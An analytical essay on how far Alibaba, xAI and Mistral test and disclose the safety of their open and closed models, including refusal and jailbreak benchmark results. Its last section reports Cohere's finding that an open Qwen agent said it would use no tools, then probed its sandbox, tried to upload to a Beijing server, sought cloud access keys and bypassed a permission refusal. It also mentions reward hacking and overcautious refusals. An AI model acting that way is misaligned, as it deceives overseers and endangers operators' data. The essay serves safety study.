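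It is usually safe to assume that outsiders have found the safety documentation a company has published, but there are exceptions. Qwen3-4B's results are in a document about a different model, and the Qwen team explained Qwen4-Max's data filter on WeChat, where few researchers outside China would look. Documents can also disappear, as Z.ai's public list of software flaws did.

#### Tests that the public doesn't see

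The third premise is much weaker, because there is direct evidence of private testing. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, says in ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment* that companies in China must run a battery of tests and submit the results, which takes many hours of staff time. In 2023, companies held back models for three to six months while regulators worked out the rules.

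But nearly all of this work concerns political content and social issues. Sheehan's account supports the claim that Alibaba tests its models in private, but gives no reason to think the company tests whether they would help with a virus or a cyberattack. The rules also don't require testing how a downloaded copy behaves in another country after someone removes its refusals.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, has also tested Qwen models. In July 2025 it published evaluations of 15 models: nine from Qwen, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the institute rated one model as "controllable risk", three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. Most of the reported results are anonymous.

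Still, only four models were in the two lowest classes, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. A person choosing a Qwen model can't find out which ones. The tests clearly took place, but they wouldn't help Alibaba in a count like SemiAnalysis's, which requires a result for a named model.

For Grok 4, too, the lack of a report at launch probably doesn't mean a lack of testing, since xAI's adviser said that the company had run tests. But some of the results that xAI published weeks later may come from tests run after the launch, so the critics could have been partly right about the testing as well as the missing report.

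#### How much silence lowers the odds

The weight of a missing report depends on how often the developer publishes. Let $t$ be the share of models that developers tested and $d$ the share for which they published a result. If every published result comes from a real test, the share of tested models among those with no published result is

$$\frac{t-d}{1-d}$$

Suppose the nine Chinese developers tested half of their models. With SemiAnalysis's figure of 3.6% for $d$, the formula gives 48%, so learning that a model has no published result should lower the estimated chance that somebody tested it only from 50% to 48%. The change is small because nearly every release lacks a report, whether or not the model was tested.

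Another developer might also test half of its models but publish nine out of ten results. Then $d$ is 45%, and only 9% of the models without a published result were tested, so a missing report strongly suggests that this developer didn't test the model.

xAI is closer to the second case for the models it currently sells, since it has published cards for most of them since August 2025. The missing card for Grok 4.7 is therefore more worrying than a missing card for a small Qwen model, and the gap has already lasted longer than the wait for Grok 4's. For Grok 2 the inference is weaker, because xAI has never made a habit of publishing cards for models it has replaced.

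A company may also disclose different amounts about its open and closed models. The EU's documentation duty covers closed models but exempts many open ones, and large customers of a hosted service may ask for test results in confidence. A closed model with no public report is therefore more likely to have a private one than an open model with no public report. So it is risky to conclude that two models had equal safety work because outsiders found nothing for either, as with Mistral's closed Medium 3 and open Large 3.

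#### Safety work without a test result

The fourth premise fails in some cases. A developer can remove dangerous texts from its data, or train a model to refuse, without publishing a number or even measuring the effect properly. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3. This is safety work on an open model, but it doesn't have to produce a test score.

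In another example, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June on reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. According to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, the team concluded that reward hacking is an unavoidable result of training hard towards an imperfect goal and can't simply be patched. Such research can make every later model safer without adding a safety result to any model's documentation.

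Still, it would be strange for a developer to do a lot of safety training and have no results at all. A team that trains a model to refuse will usually want to know whether the training worked. If it uses reinforcement learning, it needs a score for every answer, so it will have numbers whether or not it publishes them. If Alibaba or Mistral did a lot of safety training on its open models, it could probably publish a refusal rate with little effort.

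#### Where the private-testing reply runs out

Companies may have run safety tests without publishing them, as SemiAnalysis acknowledges about its own count. But a company could say this about any model, whether or not it had tested it, so saying it isn't evidence that the tests took place. It leaves that question as open as it was before anyone searched for documentation.

Private test results are also of little use to people who run open models and have to choose their own filters. A developer that hosts its model can act on the results itself. Withholding results therefore hurts users of open models more, even if the developer tested its open and hosted models equally well.

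A developer may have reasons to withhold bad results in particular. Ding and Anderson report that in October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce proposed to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Under such a ban, a company that hopes to offer its weights worldwide would have good reason to test for this ability and equally good reason not to publish a high score. If the rule takes effect, it could become even harder to tell what it means when a company publishes no results from hacking tests.

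### Evidence that could tell the two apart

Dated records would be the best evidence. If Alibaba now published an old safety test of Qwen3, the date of the test files would matter more than the score, because it would show whether the company had the result when it released the weights. An auditor could confirm the date without publishing the test questions, which would address the reasonable worry that a public test of weapons knowledge might help people who would misuse it.

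EU regulators can already ask for such records on closed models, but the exemption for open ones probably covers most small Qwen and Ministral models.

Job postings are a less direct source, but companies can't easily avoid publishing them. Epoch AI, a research institute, read more than 1,600 postings from six Chinese developers, including Alibaba, to learn what they are trying to build (*What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*). Someone could use the same method to count jobs testing models for dangerous abilities, and to see whether those jobs are in the Qwen team or the cloud business. Testers in the Qwen team could work on both open and closed models, while moderators in the cloud business would mostly protect the hosted ones. However, postings show what a company wants to do and don't cover the staff it already has.

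Employees could sometimes confirm whether a company skipped a safety test. Colville writes that many Chinese developers withhold the details of internal safety tests and have no whistleblower policy, so outsiders are less likely to hear from employees who know about a skipped test.

Outsiders can also look for signs of safety training by testing open models themselves. If a downloaded model reliably refuses harmful requests, its developer almost certainly trained it to, even if the model card doesn't mention it. If the model answers most of them, the developer either did little refusal training or did it badly. The weights can't show whether, or how thoroughly, a developer tested for dangerous capabilities, because such evaluations measure a model without changing it.

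## Outside tests of the models' behaviour

Outsiders can test how a model behaves even if its developer has published nothing about its safety. To see whether a company's open models are less safe than its closed ones, a tester would give both the same prompts and use the same settings and judge. A search found one such comparison for Alibaba, using closed models from September 2024. On average, the closed models refused somewhat more malware requests than the open ones, but a filter on Alibaba's servers could explain the gap. Most other outside results cover only one of a company's model lines.

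The companies do little to invite outside tests. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute had found no public programme at Alibaba or Mistral that rewards people for reporting flaws. xAI had one for conventional security holes, but it excluded problems with the model's behaviour, such as ways around Grok's refusals.

### Alibaba's models on the same malware requests

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), researchers asked models for help with malware and disguised the requests in 11 ways, such as writing them in a cipher or in a language with little training text. The table gives the average share of disguised requests that each Qwen model refused.

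| Model | Status | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max | Closed | 63.2% |
| Qwen-Coder-Turbo | Closed | 58.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | Open-weight | 49.7% |
| Qwen-Plus | Closed | 48.6% |
| Qwen-Turbo | Closed | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | Open-weight | 38.4% |

The closed models average about 54% and the open ones about 44%. But the two open models differ by 11 points, which is more than the gap between the two groups. The smaller open model also refused more often than two of the closed models did.

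The closed Qwen-Coder-Turbo is most comparable to the two open Coder models, since all three are for programming. It leads one by 9 points and the other by 20. The researchers list only its version date, not its size, so it's hard to tell which open model is the better comparison.

The models' ranking by refusal rate also depends on how the harmful request is disguised. Qwen-Max, Alibaba's flagship, refused 53% of requests that hid the harmful part in fragments, while the larger open model refused only 9%. When requests were disguised with ciphers, the smaller open model refused 93% and Qwen-Max refused 65%.

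Even the 9-point lead might have nothing to do with training. Suppose Qwen-Coder-Turbo and the smaller open model had the same training and both refused 49.7% of the requests. If a filter on Alibaba's server then blocked a share $f$ of the rest, the hosted model's refusal rate would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.497)(1 - f)$$

This comes to 58.8% when $f$ is about 18%, so even a weak filter would be enough. Alibaba can change its server-side checks at any time, so repeating the test today wouldn't show which checks were running then.

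### One model from each company

The Future of Life Institute's grading sheets collect results from several public benchmarks, retrieved in May 2026. The sheets cover one model per company, so they can't show a gap between a company's open and closed models.

| Test | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (closed) | Grok 4.3 (closed) | Mistral Large 3 (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety, average (higher is better) | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
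| HarmBench, one part of HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| TrustLLM, safety part (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Hazardous virology questions not refused | 99.5% | 43.9% | 100% |
| MASK, dishonest answers under pressure | 38.5% | 48.3% | 58.6% |
| Agent Red Teaming (lower is better) | Not available | 90.1 | 90.9 |

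HELM Safety is a Stanford collection of five tests, four of them scored by other language models. HarmBench, the part on which Mistral did especially badly, tests resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench has 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories and measures how many of the prompts a model appropriately refuses.

Mistral Large 3, the open model, has the worst score in every row, but its open release may not be the cause. Z.ai also publishes its flagship weights, and its GLM 5.1 scored 0.94 on AIR-Bench, the highest of the eight models tested. Mistral's low score more likely reflects how much refusal training it chose to give the model, which would fit its view that deployers should add their own safeguards.

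Part of Mistral's deficit on HELM Safety probably reflects answer formatting rather than safety. One of the five tests, BBQ, uses multiple-choice questions about social bias and requires an exact match with the correct answer. Large 3 scored 0.14, well below the one third expected from guessing among three options, and Google's Gemini scored 0.00. Scores that low suggest that the models gave their answers in the wrong format. Without BBQ, Mistral averages 0.81, compared with 0.94 for Grok and 0.99 for Qwen, and its HarmBench result is still poor.

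Mistral reports a refusal rate of 96.6% for Large 4, but the figure comes from tests other than HarmBench, so it doesn't show how much the company has improved. Running HarmBench on Large 4 would show this.

The virology result is the most worrying one for Alibaba. Experts chose advanced laboratory questions that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone cause severe harm. The benchmark treats lower scores as better, so the figures must give the share of questions that a model didn't refuse. Alibaba's closed flagship refused almost none of them, like Mistral's open one, even though Alibaba's model had the best HELM Safety score of all the models tested. Its refusal training evidently covered familiar kinds of harm much better than expert biology.

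Alibaba announced training against CBRN risks about half a year later, with Qwen4-Max. If that training works, Qwen4-Max should do far better on the same questions.

Grok 4.3's rate of dishonest answers on MASK was just under xAI's own limit of 50%. The closed Grok and the open Mistral model did almost equally badly on Agent Red Teaming, which tests whether people can misuse an AI agent or mislead it with planted instructions.

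### Telling the model from its host

Grok's better virology score is a good example of a refusal rate that might belong to the server. xAI has used filters for biological weapons since 2025, at least on some of its services. Two very different situations would produce the published figure of 43.9%:

- Grok's weights refuse none of the questions, as with Large 3, and xAI's filters block 56.1% of them.
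- The weights refuse 56.1% by themselves, and no filter is running.

A downloaded copy would answer everything in the first situation but would keep the 56.1% refusal rate in the second. In xAI's later internal test, apparently run without filters, Grok 4.6 refused 90.7% of severe biology questions. Training therefore probably contributes to refusals, but it is hard to say how much it contributed in Grok 4.3, because xAI tested a newer model on different questions.

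The way a tester records blocked requests can also change the measured refusal rate. Alibaba's paid guardrail returns an error message when it blocks something. Suppose a model itself refuses 500 of 1,000 requests, and the guardrail blocks another 100 answers with an error. The refusal rate is 60% if the tester counts the errors as refusals, 56% if she drops them from the sample, and 50% if her script counts them as ordinary answers.

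The same problem affects open models that are too large for most researchers to run themselves, because a rented copy may come with the host's own filter or standing instruction. The score published for the model would then reflect protection that people who download it don't get.

The cleanest solution is to compare identical weights. A tester could send the same prompts, with the same instructions and settings, to a downloaded copy of Large 4 and to Mistral's API. Any difference larger than chance would come from Mistral's servers. A tester could do the same at Alibaba with the August versions of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B and Qwen3.8-Max.

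Comparisons need to account for settings, which can produce a gap even without a filter. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) tested the open Qwen3-8B on undisguised harmful requests. The model answered 99.0% safely in direct mode and 97.3% with step-by-step reasoning, so the share of unsafe answers nearly tripled with the same weights. This matters for the Qwen3.8 pair because Alibaba lists the option to switch off reasoning among the hosted version's extras.

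The judge in that study was Alibaba's own guard model, Qwen3Guard, which may overlook the same things as the Qwen models it judges. The study also shows why refusals and safe answers should be counted separately. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 96.5% of the requests, but the judge rated only 94.8% of its answers safe. Some answers were therefore labelled both refused and unsafe, either because the model declined and then helped anyway or because one of the labels was wrong.

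### Jailbreak tests of open Qwen and closed Grok models

*aiXamine* (2026) found that the small open Qwen models resisted jailbreaks better than closed models from other companies, so open models are not always easier to jailbreak. The table gives scores out of 100, and a higher score means that a model resisted more attacks.

| Model | Status | PAIR (adaptive attack) | Jailbroken | Cipher | Overall |
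|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open-weight | 99 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 98 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Open-weight | 98 | 99.8 | 98.7 | 98.8 |
| Grok 4.1 | Closed | 38 | 99.1 | 97.1 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 23 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 73.2 |
| Grok 3 | Closed | 0 | 68.4 | 73.7 | 47.4 |

In PAIR, a second language model attacks the target by repeatedly rewriting a request in response to the target's answers. This is much harder to withstand than a fixed list of jailbreaks, which a developer can train against in advance. The difference may explain why xAI's own results for Grok 4 look so much better, with at most about 1% of harmful requests succeeding. xAI's results roughly match the outside testers' for ready-made jailbreaks, and the weakness appears when the attacker adapts.

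An automated attacker got past Grok 3's refusals every time while the model was still closed. Musk has promised to release its weights, so xAI would be giving people a model with weak refusals even before anyone retrained it.

The Qwen scores are surprisingly high. All four open Qwen3.5 models, including one with only 9 billion parameters, beat Anthropic's Claude-4.5, which scored 98.5. Alibaba may have trained them thoroughly against this kind of attack. The models may also have sometimes used their whole output on reasoning and never reached a reply, which a judge could count as safe. Reading a sample of the outputs would show which explanation is right.

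A larger model of the same generation did less well on a different benchmark. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) tested four models on safety questions in Chinese. The open Qwen3.5-397B-A17B gave unsafe answers in 11.1% of the cases that had a clear verdict, and in 4.2% the answer was detailed enough to act on. It was still the safest of the four, and Kimi-K2.5 was the least safe, at 28.4%. Qwen also refused many harmless questions, so some of its safety came from excessive caution.

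These results make it unlikely that Alibaba reserved ordinary refusal training for its closed models. The open Qwen3.5 models and the closed Qwen3.6-Max-Preview all score near the top of their respective jailbreak tests. But a test can't show which of two models is safer when both score 99%, and none of these studies tested the open models on the virology questions that the closed one failed.

Open models also have trouble sticking to a narrow task. *OffTopicEval* (2025) set up models as assistants for a particular job, such as human resources, and gave them unrelated requests. After accepting one disguised off-topic request, Qwen3 (30B) refused 80.6% of openly off-topic requests, down from 99.9%. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had at first refused nearly all openly off-topic requests, but its refusals of disguised ones fell by about 64%. The off-topic requests weren't harmful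 in themselves. Still, Mistral recommends standing instructions to limit what a model is used for, and this test suggests that they become unreliable once a user has got around them.

### Safeguards after further training

All of these scores are for models as their developers supplied them, before any retraining. The Future of Life Institute found no "tamper-resistant safeguards" in Grok-1, Mistral Large 3 or the open Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models. Such safeguards would make it harder to remove a model's refusals by retraining it.

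A high jailbreak score for an open model is therefore useful to a company that runs the original weights, but it is little help in predicting what a malicious user could get from a modified copy. Qwen3.5's lead over Mistral could shrink or disappear in modified copies.

A firm might also unintentionally make a Qwen model less likely to refuse harmful requests by training it on ordinary data, such as old customer emails. To measure this, a tester would run the same harmful prompts before and after training, using several model sizes and several harmless datasets. She should also check whether the model can still do its normal work, because a damaged model may give fewer harmful answers only because its answers are worse in general.

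### Cohere's report on a Qwen upload attempt

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to Beijing during a security test. One of the main reasons to use an open model is that a company can keep its data on its own machines, and the attempted transfer threatened that.

#### What Cohere observed

Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Alibaba's preview of the Qwen4 architecture, on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark in which AI agents do the work of a security analyst. The model's task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. People had downloaded the model more than three million times since 24 August, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*.

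Qwen3.8 wrote in its reasoning that it would not use any tools. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, it then listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings and tried to upload a short test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage location in Beijing. The upload failed because the test environment had no outside connection.

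Cohere saw this in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and the model wrote a normal detection rule when Cohere reran the same prompt. At that rate, a service that handles 10 million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such attempts.

To look for the cause, Cohere wrote the beginning of a network command and had the model complete it hundreds of times, a technique called prefilling. In 23% to 36% of the completions, the model tried to reach an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added an option to the command that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. In another test, the model tried an action that it lacked the administrator rights for, and used a Linux trick to get around the refusal.

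#### A habit from training, or a way to send data home?

Outside researchers quickly rejected the idea of deliberate spying. As The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* explains, Alibaba probably trained the model on thousands of practice tasks, and if it routinely stored files from these on its own cloud, the model could have learned to save files there. The details fit this explanation fairly well. The model sent a placeholder with nothing worth stealing, and Alibaba's own September study had already found Qwen3.8 trying to leave its test environment. But a real attempt to steal data might also begin with a trial upload, and Cohere says it can't tell a learned habit from an attempted theft.

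Critics objected that prefilling steers the model towards the behaviour under investigation. Adding a single option raised the rate from 4% to 92%, which supports their objection. These percentages measure what the model can be led to do, and only the rate of less than one in 100,000 describes what it does unprompted. According to Cohere, the original upload attempt happened without prefilling, so the objection doesn't apply to it.

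Cohere has a commercial interest in the result. It sells what it calls "sovereign AI" to businesses and governments and competes with free models such as Qwen, as CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports. The test also came from Cohere's new cybersecurity business. But after developers asked for more evidence, the company published its raw records and a script to reproduce the behaviour.

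Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that one initial sceptic read those records and found strong evidence that the model can invent suspicious web addresses, but none that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. The sceptic checked Cohere's records, which is weaker than independently repeating the test. On 27 October, Cornelißen noted that Alibaba had not answered inquiries from VentureBeat and The Register.

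#### The closed sibling

Alibaba also sells a hosted version, Qwen3.8-Flash, based on Flash-Next. Pangeanic, a language-technology company, warns that the hosted version's tools and behaviour differ from those of a local copy. Press accounts of Cohere's work mention no test of the hosted version, so they provide no evidence that the open model is worse than the hosted one.

Testing the hosted version would take a lot of calls. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each call, the number of calls needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is

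$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

For a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 calls, and many more to compare two rates reliably. Prefilling could reduce the number, but only if Alibaba's API allows it, and the tester would have to use the same prefilled text for both models.

Even if both versions behave identically, the consequences differ. Customers of the hosted service already send their prompts to Alibaba, so an upload from Alibaba's own tools to its cloud reveals little that the company couldn't already see. The same upload from a downloaded copy could give Alibaba a firm's private files, which it was never supposed to have. The firm can prevent this by blocking the model's outside connections, as Cohere's test environment did, but it has to set up the block itself.
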